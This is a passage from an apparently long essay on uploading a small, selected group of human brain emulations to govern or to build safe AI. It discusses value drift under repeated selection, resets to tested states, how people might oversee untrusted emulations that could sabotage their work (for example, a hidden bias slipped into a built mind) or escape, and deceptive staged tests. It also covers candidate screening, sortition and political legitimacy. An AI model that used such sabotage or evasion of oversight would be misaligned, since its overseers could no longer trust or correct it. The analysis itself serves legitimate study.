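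If the tests measure only problem-solving, nothing protects the copies' other traits. Suppose that each round has 1,000 altered copies, which vary in test scores and, separately, in how much they care about other people. The best copy will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the changes that raise scores have no connection with caring, the winner's level of caring is a matter of luck, and after 25 rounds it will typically have moved about five standard deviations up or down. If the changes that raise scores also tend to reduce caring, with a correlation of only −0.2, caring falls by about 0.65 standard deviations a round, and by 16 after 25 rounds. These figures are invented, and real brains may not vary so neatly, but any side effect of this kind would build up over repeated rounds of selection.

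The experimenters could also test whether each winner still cared and reject those that didn't. This would work only while the tests were hard to fool, and each round would produce copies better at fooling them.

Leaving a long time between rounds should reduce the damage. With ten subjective years, an improved copy could study what the last round had done to it and design a safer procedure for the next. Eventually it might understand brains well enough to improve itself with hardly any further drift. It could also stop while it was only a little smarter than a human and work on designing a safe AI instead. But the copies would understand themselves least in the early rounds, and each would have to judge whether its values had survived using a mind that had just been altered.

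The experiments would be fairly slow on early hardware. By the memo's central estimate, running 1,000 copies at once would take 20 million chips, half the world total it gives for the end of 2026. The copies would also need time to attempt hard problems, because nobody has a quick test for whether a mind has become better at philosophy.

If the process goes partly wrong, the result could be anything from a slightly worse future to one worse than extinction. An AI with goals unrelated to people might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to keep them alive and suffering. An altered emulation would start with human motives, which include wanting other people around and, in some people, enjoying power over them. If selection removed its compassion but left those motives, it might keep people alive to dominate them.

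Some changes to the emulations' values might do little harm. A ruler who came to care half as much about art and twice as much about sport could still provide plenty of both, given enough resources. It would be much worse if she stopped valuing art altogether, because she would then have no reason to provide any. And if her compassion weakened relative to her cruelty, extra resources wouldn't help, because she couldn't act on one without going against the other.

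### Rivals who build less human minds

Somebody who doesn't care about preserving human values can make changes that a cautious group would refuse. One company might employ only faithful emulations, while a rival builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory, compared with a human's seven or so. These minds could also split into several parts, work on different problems and merge again. If they are much more productive, the cautious company may have to imitate its rival or go out of business.

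Shulman expects similar pressure among emulations that compete for hardware. If an alteration raises output but might also cause insanity or a change of values, a lineage may have to accept it or be priced out of the hardware it needs. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) describes how values could change without anyone editing the uploads. When copying is fast and cheap, people willing to make many copies of themselves will soon outnumber those who aren't, so evolution can again change human values quickly. Most uploads would then value life even when it was hard or short. Hanson still expected total wealth to rise.

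A law against reckless modification might protect the cautious company. A way for emulations to improve themselves without losing their values or much speed might also protect it, because a modest early lead could then be enough to stay ahead. Supporters of a singleton would remove the rivals altogether. But the pressure to take risks would be greatest during the race to form the singleton, and Shulman warns that emulations might acquire quite inhuman values before they managed it. The winners would then have permanent control, with whatever values they had at the end of the race.

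Early emulations would be too expensive to compete with one another for ordinary jobs, so the pressure would come mainly from governments and AI companies. A halt to AI development would remove much of this pressure if it also covered radically altered emulations. Otherwise, a company could start with a human scan and edit it until it was human only in origin.

### Starting again from a tested state

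Shulman would keep an army of copies loyal by replacing each one with a fresh copy of a tested state before experience changes it. The same method is a remedy for drift in values among the first batch of emulations. He would also use such resets in treaty inspections, so that a country could let foreign inspectors see everything, knowing they would forget it afterwards.

According to *The Age of Em*, emulations could save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. Early ones probably couldn't save that often, because at 1 to 3.5 petabytes per copy, each emulation would fill 288 to about 1,000 petabytes in a subjective day unless it stored only what had changed. But undoing a change in values requires only one good copy, which the keepers can reuse as often as they like.

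Frequent resets might cause few problems for a guard or a clerk. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies that last only a few hours. But a ruler has to learn from experience. The table uses the earlier example of 100 emulations that run for two years at five times human speed, so each lives through ten subjective years.

| Time before a reset | Longest job one copy can do | Copies ended in two years |
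|---|---|---|
| One hour | Answer a question from a briefing | 8.76 million |
| One day | Read a long report and decide | 365,000 |
| One week | Take part in a short negotiation | About 52,000 |
| One year | Write a book or run a department | 1,000 |

With weekly resets, the government would lose the long, unbroken thought that was its main reason for paying so much.

Copies could leave notes for their successors. But if each week's notes take an hour to read, then after forty weeks a copy that works forty hours a week will spend all its time reading. In one experiment, people tried to solve maths problems in relay. Each person had ten minutes and only their predecessors' notes. The groups found this difficult, though it isn't clear whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software.

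Shorter summaries would save time but give their writer a lot of influence. If a copy at the end of a bad week writes that the farmers' representatives are liars, every later copy may start work believing it. The government's values could change through the notes even if every new copy's brain were exactly as the testers had left it. Resets also don't protect against reasoning mistakes the tested state is prone to, because an argument that fools one copy will probably fool the next.

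The keepers could compromise by letting a copy learn for a year, testing it again and adopting its latest state as the new standard. Small losses would then add up. If the copy kept 98% of its values each year, it would have only 36% of the original ones after fifty years. The keepers could notice this more easily if they compared every new state with the original. Alternatively, long-running copies could do the research and give advice, while fresh copies of the original made the decisions. This would keep the decision-makers' values stable, but they would know only what their advisers told them about events since their selection.

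### Using bad emulations to build good ones

Resetting an emulation helps only if there is a trustworthy earlier state to return to. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers what to do if there isn't one. The first productive emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom researchers had gradually altered to work better. A company or state that waited for faithful copies of stable, ethical people could lose an enormous advantage to one that didn't. The longer faithful copies took to develop, the more likely untrustworthy emulations would be to come into wide use.

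Shulman suggests shortening the wait by having the untrustworthy emulations do research under human supervision. With hardware a hundred times faster, trusted emulations could do the work of a human development team a hundred times as quickly, unless something else held them up. Untrusted ones would make slower progress, because people would have to check their work for sabotage and prevent them from escaping, but Shulman argues that the gains could still be large.

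Suppose a project would take a human team 100 weeks, and people need ten weeks to check the emulations' work. At a hundred times human speed, the emulations finish in one week, so the project takes 11 weeks, about nine times as fast as the human team. At five times human speed, they finish in 20 weeks, so the project takes 30 weeks, only about three times as fast. At the higher speed, checking takes ten of the 11 weeks, so speeding up the checking would help much more than speeding up the emulations.

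Checking would be especially hard because the product is a mind. A resentful emulation could add a tiny bias to every serotonin connection, and inspectors might miss it if they looked at the parts one by one. Having emulations of several people review each other's work would make such sabotage harder to hide, unless they all resented their treatment, which they might have good reason to do.

### Drift and moral growth

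Preventing all change would defeat much of the proposal's purpose. Supporters want the first batch to spend years thinking about moral questions, which has little point if the answers can't affect what its members care about. Someone chosen for exceptional kindness in 1800 might still have thought it natural that a married woman couldn't own property, and few people today would want that person's opinions preserved forever.

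Some changes come from learning more about the world. A woman who stops eating octopus because she learns that octopuses feel pain still cares about pain as much as before. If she stops caring about pain because of a fault in her software, she has lost something her earlier self would have wanted to keep. Many cases are less clear. She might lose her concern after ten years among people who found it childish and gave her clever arguments against it, and she would probably think she had matured.

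When a commenter raised this worry, Wyeth replied that people usually endorse how their values change, and that adults are much more stable than children. The commenter thought the first point was mostly a tautology, because people judge their present values by those same values. The better question is whether their earlier selves would have approved, and the commenter guessed that such approval accounts for only about a tenth of the approval people feel.

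The keepers could check an emulation's values by starting a copy saved on the day it was selected, telling the copy what its successor now wants, and letting the two argue. This would be useful for catching obvious faults, but less reliable after the successor had reflected for a century. The successor would know exactly which arguments work on its former self, and even an honest explanation might take the former self ten years to follow, by which time it would have changed too. The keepers could let several fresh copies hear the case together with critics, and delay any irreversible decision if the copies disagreed. Always requiring the earlier self to agree immediately would block most moral progress, because people rarely accept a strange moral idea the first time they hear it.

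### What testing would do to the emulations

It would be seriously wrong to use any of these safeguards on a human being. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad 2025) illustrates this with a fictional emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and gives her apparent opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she makes the wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her anxious about unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her values, which might keep them from changing but would make her useless for moral research.

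Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that the company plausibly commits. It creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. It may also wrong her in ways that no human could suffer or even imagine. They argue that anyone who tests and shapes such a mind has to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, and that this would be very difficult. They don't claim that every emulation would suffer all of them, or that ethical testing is impossible.

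The company could keep backups instead of deleting copies. Bradley and Saad reply that this means creating more people only to store them, and that somebody still has to make sure nobody wrongfully destroys the backups later. Giving Emma a pleasant life afterwards wouldn't undo the wrongs, and it would do nothing for the copies that never got one. The company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse if it won the race. But if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they use to justify themselves.

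Emma's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would have shaped the mind that gave it. Her consent would also have to be informed, and it is hard to keep someone informed while constantly deceiving her. Members of the first batch would be in a better position, because they would be real people who could agree before the scan to staged tests and to the deletion of copies, much as patients agree to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo. But a copy might change its mind after waking up. If the testers deleted it anyway, they would be relying on a promise made by someone who no longer had to face the consequences. And a copy that an experiment had badly damaged might be unable to say what it wanted.

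The problem remains even if we are unsure whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's. The last stage of her testing takes about ten billion subjective years across all her copies, so even a 1% chance means an expected 100 million years of experience that matters as much as a human's.

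At early prices, nobody could afford testing on that scale. If an hour of an emulation's thought costs $8,000, a subjective year costs about $70 million, and a billion dollars buys about 14 subjective years of tests. The expense would limit both the harm testers could do and what they could learn about the candidates. Very short tests would be much cheaper. Yudkowsky worries that running millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each might create millions of people and kill them. Running a million brains for that long would cost about $22 million in chip time, not counting the time needed to load each one.

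He would prefer the builders to check individual neurons and connections, and then small pieces of cortex, so that they never had to run a whole brain just to test the method. This would avoid much of the moral problem with checking that a copy was accurate, if the builders could also rule out small errors in the same direction. It wouldn't show how a particular person behaves with power, because a small piece of cortex has no character to test.

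## Choosing the people

An emulation's keepers can reset it, test it or let it argue with its earlier self, but all of these methods use the scanned person as the standard. If the person chosen had bad values, the methods will preserve them.

Supporters of the proposal have suggested several traits to look for. Shulman wants early emulations to be benevolent and hopes they will be copies of stable people. Wyeth would choose the first few batches for philosophical competence, so that they don't lock in a mistake about what people should want. Dai replied that many people would oppose a group whose views were unlike their own, which is a reason to make the group representative too.

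### Where the criteria conflict

Dai uses religion as an example. He thinks philosophical skill either correlates with atheism or causes it, so a group chosen for that skill would contain far too many atheists. If 10% of the world's people were atheists and they got 70 of 100 places, an atheist would be 21 times as likely as anyone else to get a place. To a devout Muslim or Catholic, most members of a group with power over schools, medicine and perhaps death would be rejecting the most important truth there is.

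An atheist might answer that the group is unrepresentative only because it reasons well. A believer could reply that academic philosophy attracts and rewards atheists, and neither would accept the other as a judge.

A quota might help. The group is small and the world has many skilled philosophers who believe in God, so half the places could go to believers with little loss of ability. This works if skill is only correlated with atheism, but if skill causes atheism, the believers may lose their faith during years of fast reflection, and the people who had accepted them as representatives would feel cheated.

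Stability is also hard to combine with philosophical competence. Someone who follows an argument wherever it leads may reach a terrible conclusion, but if their values survive a century of argument, they may have ignored the arguments. Very kind people are often trusting, which would make a group of them easy for one less scrupulous member to exploit. A group that truly represented humanity would be only average in kindness and stability, and bad at philosophy by Wyeth's standards.

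High standards also shrink the pool of candidates quickly. If benevolence, stability and philosophical skill are unrelated, one person in a million is in the top 1% for all three, or 8,000 people worldwide. If 1% of them would agree to a scan that destroys the brain, 80 are left, too few for a representative group of 100. Accepting the top 10% on each measure leaves 80,000 willing people, if someone can find them.

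### Who would come forward

If nobody chose the first people to be uploaded, they would be whoever volunteered. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers can map the brain's connections only after death but have to record its activity during life. Detailed recordings require invasive methods such as inserting electrodes. An early volunteer might therefore face brain surgery and then a scan that ends her biological life, with no guarantee that anything will wake up.

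The waiting list for the start-up Nectome gives some indication of who finds uploading attractive. In 2018, Nectome began taking refundable $10,000 deposits for a future service that would preserve brains well enough to simulate later. Its co-founder Robert McIntyre told MIT Technology Review that the experience would be identical to physician-assisted suicide (*A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*). About 25 people joined the list, according to IBTimes UK (*Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation*). They included Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other supporters of Silicon Valley's life-extension movement. The group was about as large as some proposed first batches of uploads, but few people would consider it a fair sample of humanity.

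In a survey reported in *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), 1,007 English-speaking adults read a story about a scientist who uploads his mind while his body dies, and then judged what he did. People who scored higher for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, approved slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy, but found only a weak one that didn't hold up in all their analyses. People who gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, such as accepting that one may kill a bystander to save several people, also approved more (a correlation of 0.26). Some would welcome this willingness in a ruler, and others would find it alarming.

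A correlation of 0.18 is small, since it accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval. It matters more if only the keenest people volunteer. If approval and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve and the volunteers are the 1% who approve most, about 3% of them would be among the most Machiavellian 1% of the population, three times the normal rate. But participants were asked whether the scientist had acted rightly, not whether they would do the same, and people often approve of things they don't want to do themselves.

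Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, examined religious beliefs in the same sample. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among the unsure and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. Volunteers would therefore probably lean secular even before anyone screened them for their philosophical views. Approval was also lower among people who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things.

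People who are already dying may be better candidates than these results suggest. A healthy forty-year-old who volunteers for a destructive scan is either reckless or extraordinarily committed, but a terminally ill woman of seventy gives up only a few months of life, a choice that ordinary, cautious people could make. She would also have a long record for others to examine. But good preservation has to start within minutes of death, so she would probably have to combine it with an assisted death, which many countries don't allow. Her illness or its treatment might also have affected her brain, and the selectors would have little time to get to know her.

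Using brains that are already in storage would avoid asking anyone to die. A commenter on LessWrong called this the obvious solution, and suggested handing out books about AI risk at cryonics conventions so that the people preserved would be cautious ones. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes emulation as a highly polarising idea even among people who work on preservation, partly because many doubt that the emulation would be the same person. Some stored people would presumably have refused. An advantage of choosing the dead is that most of them never knew anyone would consider them for this job, so they had no reason to fake a good character. However, nobody can interview them or record their living brains.

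### Tests that candidates want to pass

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that it would be crucial to screen the first people uploaded for malevolence. By this they mean high levels of four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They think the first uploads could shape everything that follows, so one sadist among them might be a disaster. Screening could also give the new population far fewer malevolent people than any human society has had.

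Candidates can lie. The questionnaire in the 2021 survey asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". An anonymous participant earning four euros has little reason to hide the truth, but a clever manipulator who wants to rule the world will say that he strongly disagrees. An honest candidate may remember a few occasions and admit to them, so the test could reject more honest people than dangerous ones.

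Official diagnoses don't help much. Althaus and Baumann point out that doctors and courts mostly meet people whose traits have already got them into trouble, so those with good self-control go undiagnosed. The standard psychopathy checklist has twenty items, some about cruelty, grandiosity and lack of guilt, and others about impulsiveness and poor planning. Someone who is cruel and patient scores lower overall than someone who is cruel and impulsive, but is probably more dangerous in power. *Reimagining Malevolence* similarly argues that current tests find the most visibly harmful people, who may not be the most harmful.

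Former colleagues and relatives know more about a candidate than a questionnaire can reveal, and governments already interview them before granting top-secret clearances. But a charming candidate may have fooled them too, or may bribe them. Even experienced politicians misjudge people they have every reason to study. Churchill once said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but he mistakenly thought his own trust in Stalin was justified.

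Brain scans would be harder to fake. A scanner might detect pleasure when a candidate watches someone suffer. But researchers would have to develop the test mostly on diagnosed psychopaths, so it might miss those who had never been caught. Some personality tests are designed to hide what they measure, but Althaus and Baumann's brief look at the research suggested that the few available don't work well.

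Emulation allows a better test, because testers could put copies through Shulman's staged situations. Apart from the moral objections, the problem is that these tests can happen only after the candidate's brain is gone, so anyone who fails has given up her biological life for nothing. The testers would also have to decide whether to keep running an emulation they had just judged too dangerous to have power.

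None of these methods would be perfect, but they could still help. Suppose that 1% of candidates have a dangerous trait, and that a test catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are dangerous, and 10 of those pass. Of the 9,900 others, 8,910 pass. So 10 of the 8,920 people who pass are dangerous, or about 0.11%, which is roughly a ninth of the original share.

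The same test rejects 1,080 people, of whom only 90 are dangerous. About 92% of those rejected are harmless, so publishing the results would ruin many innocent people's reputations. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could also use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

The result depends heavily on how many volunteers are dangerous and how well they can deceive the test. If 3% of volunteers are dangerous, the share among those accepted rises to 0.34%. If only 1% are dangerous but they are skilled enough that the test catches just 20% of them, the share is 0.89%, barely lower than with no screening. A second test would help a lot if it made different mistakes from the first. An interview and character references might make the same mistakes, because the same charm works on both.

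### How large the group should be

A larger group is more likely to include somebody dangerous. Whether this matters depends on what one member can do alone. The table assumes that members are different people, chosen independently, that 1% of candidates are dangerous before testing, and that the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones.

| Size of group | At least one dangerous member, no test | At least one, after the test | Dangerous majority, no test |
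|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.11% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.34% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.1% | About 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 | 63% | 11% | Practically zero |

If the group decides everything by majority vote and can enforce its decisions, a hundred members are much safer than one, because the others can outvote a sadist. But if any member can secretly design a weapon or seize the machines, a hundred unscreened members are more likely than not to include someone who might. Screening them with the test lowers the risk to about one in nine, which is still a hundred times the risk from one screened person.

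Requiring everyone to agree would stop a dangerous member from acting alone, but would also let that member block anything, including a decision to give up power. Majority rule would have to count people rather than copies, because otherwise a member who obtained enough hardware could outvote the rest by duplicating himself.

Under majority rule, a larger group is safer only if fewer than half of the people eligible for it have the fault in question. Suppose that 40% of decent people would become well-meaning autocrats if they got this much power. The chance that such people form a majority is 17% in a group of ten and about 2% in a group of a hundred. But if the figure is 60%, the chance is 63% in a group of ten and 97% in a group of a hundred. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the evidence on corruption doesn't settle it. A larger group also gives less protection if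 the selectors share a blind spot, because they would make the same mistake about many candidates.

The best arrangement on these figures is a fairly large group of different people who can't do much individually. It is also the expensive option, since at the 2026 memo's price of $4 billion for an optimised scan, scanning a hundred people would cost $400 billion, not including the cost of running them.

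### Appointment, election, quotas and lotteries

A panel of experts could spend a year investigating each candidate, which no electorate could do, so appointment is probably the most effective way to find kind, stable people who are good at philosophy. But it is also the method most likely to produce a group that resembles the panel. Philosophers would tend to recognise competence in people who argue as they do, and a panel hired by an AI laboratory might favour candidates who work there.

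An election would give everyone a say, but candidates would have to campaign, and supporters of the proposal hope to avoid people who want power enough to do that. Althaus and Baumann think democracies plausibly select more trustworthy leaders than other systems do. They also worry that fierce competition for office favours ruthless people, and that some voters like leaders with some malevolent traits. Elections work tolerably well because voters can remove a politician who turns out badly. They might not be able to remove an emulation, which would make choosing one by election much riskier.

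Governments might prefer national quotas, which are familiar from international bodies. If a hundred places were divided by population, each would represent 80 million people. India and China would have about 36 between them, and only about twenty countries are large enough to get a place of their own, so the rest would have to share. Giving each country one place would require almost 200 people and would make a citizen of Iceland thousands of times as influential as a citizen of India. Either way, if governments made the nominations, a dictator would send somebody loyal to him. National quotas also don't ensure that the delegates are kind, or that they resemble their compatriots in anything other than nationality.

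A lottery is the hardest method for an ambitious person to exploit. Lotteries are already used to choose the members of citizens' assemblies, who discuss a public issue and make recommendations. More than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run such assemblies, according to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024). *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) credits the Irish assembly with leading to the legalisation of abortion in 2018, which is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can deal with a divisive moral question. But the Irish assembly was temporary and only gave advice, and voters made the decision in a referendum. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how randomly selected people would govern for decades with nobody above them.

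The lotteries used for assemblies also don't give everyone an equal chance of being chosen. Organisers invite a large random sample, but many people decline, and those who accept differ from those who don't. The organisers therefore set quotas, such as requiring half the members to be women, and draw a group from the volunteers that meets these quotas. Without quotas, a small group can easily leave out a minority by chance. If the minority makes up 10% of the population, a random group of ten has a 35% chance of including none of its members.

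Quotas give people a reason to lie about themselves when some kinds of volunteer are scarce, and a destructive scan would make some kinds very scarce. If 1,000 people volunteer for 100 places, and 20 places are reserved for a religion that only 25 of them belong to, each of those 25 has an 80% chance of a place and everyone else has about 8%. An atheist could improve his chances about tenfold by claiming to belong to that religion.

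Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, study this problem in ordinary assemblies. One existing method raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, which is fair to volunteers but can let someone guarantee himself a place by inventing the right identity. Another keeps the highest chances down, which discourages lying but can leave many volunteers with no chance. They propose a compromise that penalises chances far above or far below the average. On data from real assemblies, it was nearly as fair as the first method and nearly as resistant to lying as the second.

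No such method can remove the temptation to lie in the example, because the quota reserves 20 places for the 25 believers and leaves 80 for the other 975 volunteers. Organisers would need to recruit more believers or check what people say about themselves. A baptismal record or twenty years of attendance at a mosque would be harder to invent than an answer on a form.

Althaus and Baumann note that a lottery at best gives the group the same share of dangerous people as the whole population. That share could be lower than open competition for power would produce, but higher than careful selection would. The group also matches the population only if the people drawn agree to serve. If most refuse because the scan would destroy their brains, the lottery ends up choosing among volunteers, and the group has the same problems as any group of volunteers.

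Combining methods looks better than relying on one. Organisers could invite people at random, exclude those who fail a test for malevolence, and choose members by lot from the rest. On the figures above, this would cut the dangerous share from 1% to 0.11% and prevent anyone from picking a favourite. The group would lack most of the philosophical skill that Wyeth wants, though it could hire philosophers as advisers. Adding a philosophy exam would restore that skill but would also make atheists overrepresented again.

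### Who would choose the choosers

Somebody still has to write the test, set the pass mark and choose the quotas. These decisions can determine much of the outcome before anyone draws a name. A group chosen with a quota for nationality but not for religion would differ from one chosen with a quota for religion but not for income.

Philosophical competence is especially hard to test for, because examiners need it themselves to recognise it. Philosophers who disagree about ethics would also disagree about who is good at ethics. There are no agreed answers to check candidates against, and the people chosen are supposed to work those out over a century of reflection.

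Organisers of assemblies can limit their own discretion in the final draw. According to Baharav and Flanigan, they can publish a list of, say, 1,000 possible groups that all meet the quotas, with the names removed, and then pick one in a live lottery. Each volunteer can work out her chance by counting the groups she is in. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a selection algorithm that prevents both the organisers and the software from favouring anyone. These methods prevent cheating in the draw, but somebody could still cheat earlier by controlling who was invited or who passed the test.

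The same approach could be used one stage earlier, with a randomly selected assembly setting the criteria and appointing the examiners. Neither its members nor their relatives could become candidates, and it would be safest to fix the criteria before anyone knew who was applying. The members would need protection, as jurors do, because governments and companies would have strong reasons to bribe or threaten people whose decision might be worth more to them than control of any country. A government would still have to convene the assembly, so the process would start with an institution that nobody chose for the purpose. But that institution wouldn't need to be especially wise if it only organised a lottery that others could check.

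If the first people uploaded decided who was uploaded next, any bias in the first selection would carry over into the second, unless the original organisers had set rules for later batches and somebody outside the group could enforce them. Wyeth told Dai that, if he were among the first, he would probably try to bring in a lot of rationalists in the second batch, meaning people from roughly the community in which the two were arguing. This is an ordinary preference for people he trusts, and a group of bishops or generals would probably have a similar one.

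## Legitimacy and the social and political obstacles

Suppose the selection works, and the hundred people chosen would govern better than anyone else. Everyone would then have a good reason to take their advice. But the proposal would also let the hundred force people to obey, and being right about what to do may not entitle anyone to do that.

### Whether the best rulers have a right to rule

In Plato's *Republic* (about 375 BC), Socrates compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over who should steer, though none of them has studied navigation. They dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato thought that ruling was a skill, like navigation or medicine, and that a city should give power to philosophers who had trained until the age of fifty. He wanted rulers who would rather do something else, and he would have denied them private property so that they had less to gain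 from office. Supporters of uploading a small group want much the same kind of people in it.

The comparison with medicine is incomplete, though, because a doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it if the patient refuses. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that those people may therefore rule.

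Estlund thinks that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. He excludes some views as too unreasonable, but many mistaken views still qualify. Even if one religion were true and its priests were the best guides to right and wrong, members of other religions could reasonably reject the priests' rule. A devout person could likewise reject rule by the first batch if she thought the test of philosophical competence was really a test for atheism. Estlund defends democracy because it doesn't require people to agree on who is wise, and because he expects it to be fairly good at avoiding disasters such as famine and genocide.

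Critics answer that somebody can object to any form of government, so Estlund's requirement would rule out democracy too. He can avoid this only by deciding which objections count, and a supporter of the proposal could then ask why distrust of emulations should count.

*Authority and Expertise* objects to expert rule without relying on Estlund's requirement. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for the failings of the person who obeys, so it is justified only if very similar failings don't affect that person's decision to obey. Someone who can't read a map can still follow a mountain guide, because she can find out whether his past clients returned safely. But someone who is bad at judging what humanity should value will probably also be bad at judging who is good at it. Outsiders could check the emulations' engineering by seeing whether it worked, but they couldn't check a century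 of moral philosophy this way. The emulations could therefore earn considerable deference on technical questions, but much less on the moral questions that matter most to the proposal.

Jason Brennan makes the best-known modern case for epistocracy, rule by people who know more. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes an article in which he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He compares an electorate to a jury. Jurors who ignore the evidence and convict a man wrong him, even if each of them had an equal vote. Brennan thinks voters who ignore the evidence likewise wrong the people they govern. He says he doesn't commit Estlund's fallacy, because he claims only that incompetence is a reason to withhold power, not that expertise is enough to give anyone power.

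Brennan's argument helps the proposal less than it might seem to, because it gives grounds for disqualifying people but not for appointing anyone in their place. An exam for voters would still leave millions of people in charge. The same grounds could also disqualify the first batch of emulations. A defendant can object to a juror who has a stake in the verdict, and emulations would have a large stake in how the world divides its computers between them and everyone else. They would also have to show that they were competent to govern the world, which nobody has ever done.

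### Emergencies, limited mandates and hypothetical consent

Supporters could also use Estlund's idea of normative consent. He imagines a plane crash after which a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded, and the passenger refuses to take orders from her. Estlund argues that the refusal is wrong and that a wrongful refusal has no effect, so the passenger has to obey as if he had agreed. If a dangerous AI were months from completion and only the emulations could stop it, supporters could argue that refusing to take orders from them would also be wrong.

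*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that normative consent can't establish political authority, and that if it could, it would bind people to whichever procedure best solved the problem. That might be rule by experts rather than democracy. Estlund's two ideas would then conflict, because some people could reasonably reject experts whose authority they were supposedly wrong to refuse.

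The flight attendant also has several advantages over the first batch of emulations. Everyone can see that the plane has crashed, she already had her job before the crash, and her orders stop mattering when the ambulances arrive. The emulations would be warning of a danger that most people couldn't assess, and they would gain power if people believed them.

In an emergency, a Roman consul could name a dictator to do a specific job, normally for no more than six months. This worked reasonably well for about three centuries. Then Sulla took the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience two and a half years in a six-month term, so it could do a lot in that time. But somebody outside the group would have to declare the start and end of the emergency. The end would be hard to identify,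 because people would still know how to build dangerous machines.

A limited mandate needs less justification than general power because people give up less control. Central banks set interest rates without seeking approval, but a legislature gave them that task and can take it away. However, a team with a narrow purpose, such as stopping dangerous AI, may need very broad powers, including access to every large data centre in the world.

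Supporters might also say that people would consent if they understood the situation. Surgeons rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when a patient arrives unconscious, but they have to ask a patient who is awake, even when they are sure what a sensible person would say. Most of the world's adults can answer for themselves, so a prediction that they would agree if they understood the danger is a reason to explain it to them. The prediction also depends on who makes it, because that person has to decide which facts people would hear and how long they would think about them.

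A real emergency could therefore justify giving a group of emulations a specific job for a short time, if an institution that people already accept appointed them and could dismiss them. None of these arguments justifies the broadest version of the proposal, in which the first emulations rule permanently.

### People who are not yet alive

Even a unanimous vote would include only people alive at the time. If births continued at the present rate of about 130 million a year, a government that lasted a thousand years would rule about 130 billion people who had no part in choosing it, or about 16 for every person alive at the start.

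Supporters can answer that future people have the most to gain, because they will never live if AI kills everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe something to people who will never exist. The people who will exist are a simpler case, because they will have views about how to live, and it seems unfair to decide this for them before they exist.

Every constitution binds later generations to some extent. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and suggested that laws and constitutions should expire after that time. No country adopted his proposal, but later generations can usually amend what they inherit. Even if the living owe future people protection from extinction, they may have no right to give away those people's ability to change their government.

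### What the law would make of an emulation

A destructive scan kills the patient's body, and in most countries a doctor who kills a patient commits a crime, even at the patient's request. A parliament could pass an exemption, but it would have to decide whether the patient had died. If she had, her heirs would inherit, her marriage would end and any office she held would fall vacant, but if she hadn't, the law would have to recognise software as a person.

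The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine American state legislatures that have introduced or passed laws denying AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024. None of the nine states' measures includes an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. The Nonhuman Rights Project's court challenge to Utah's law was still pending in June 2026. By November, at least four states explicitly prohibited AI personhood, according to Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026).

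The legislators were responding to concerns other than copied human brains. Washington's bill began as a response to voters who had given legal rights to a river, and it covers AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). He wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. His bill passed the state's House 94 to 2 but probably hasn't become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that he hopes to reintroduce some of his AI ideas in new versions.

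Some of the wording would cover emulations anyway. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, still pending in June, comes close to defining an emulation when it defines AI as any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning, and that produces outputs by computational methods.

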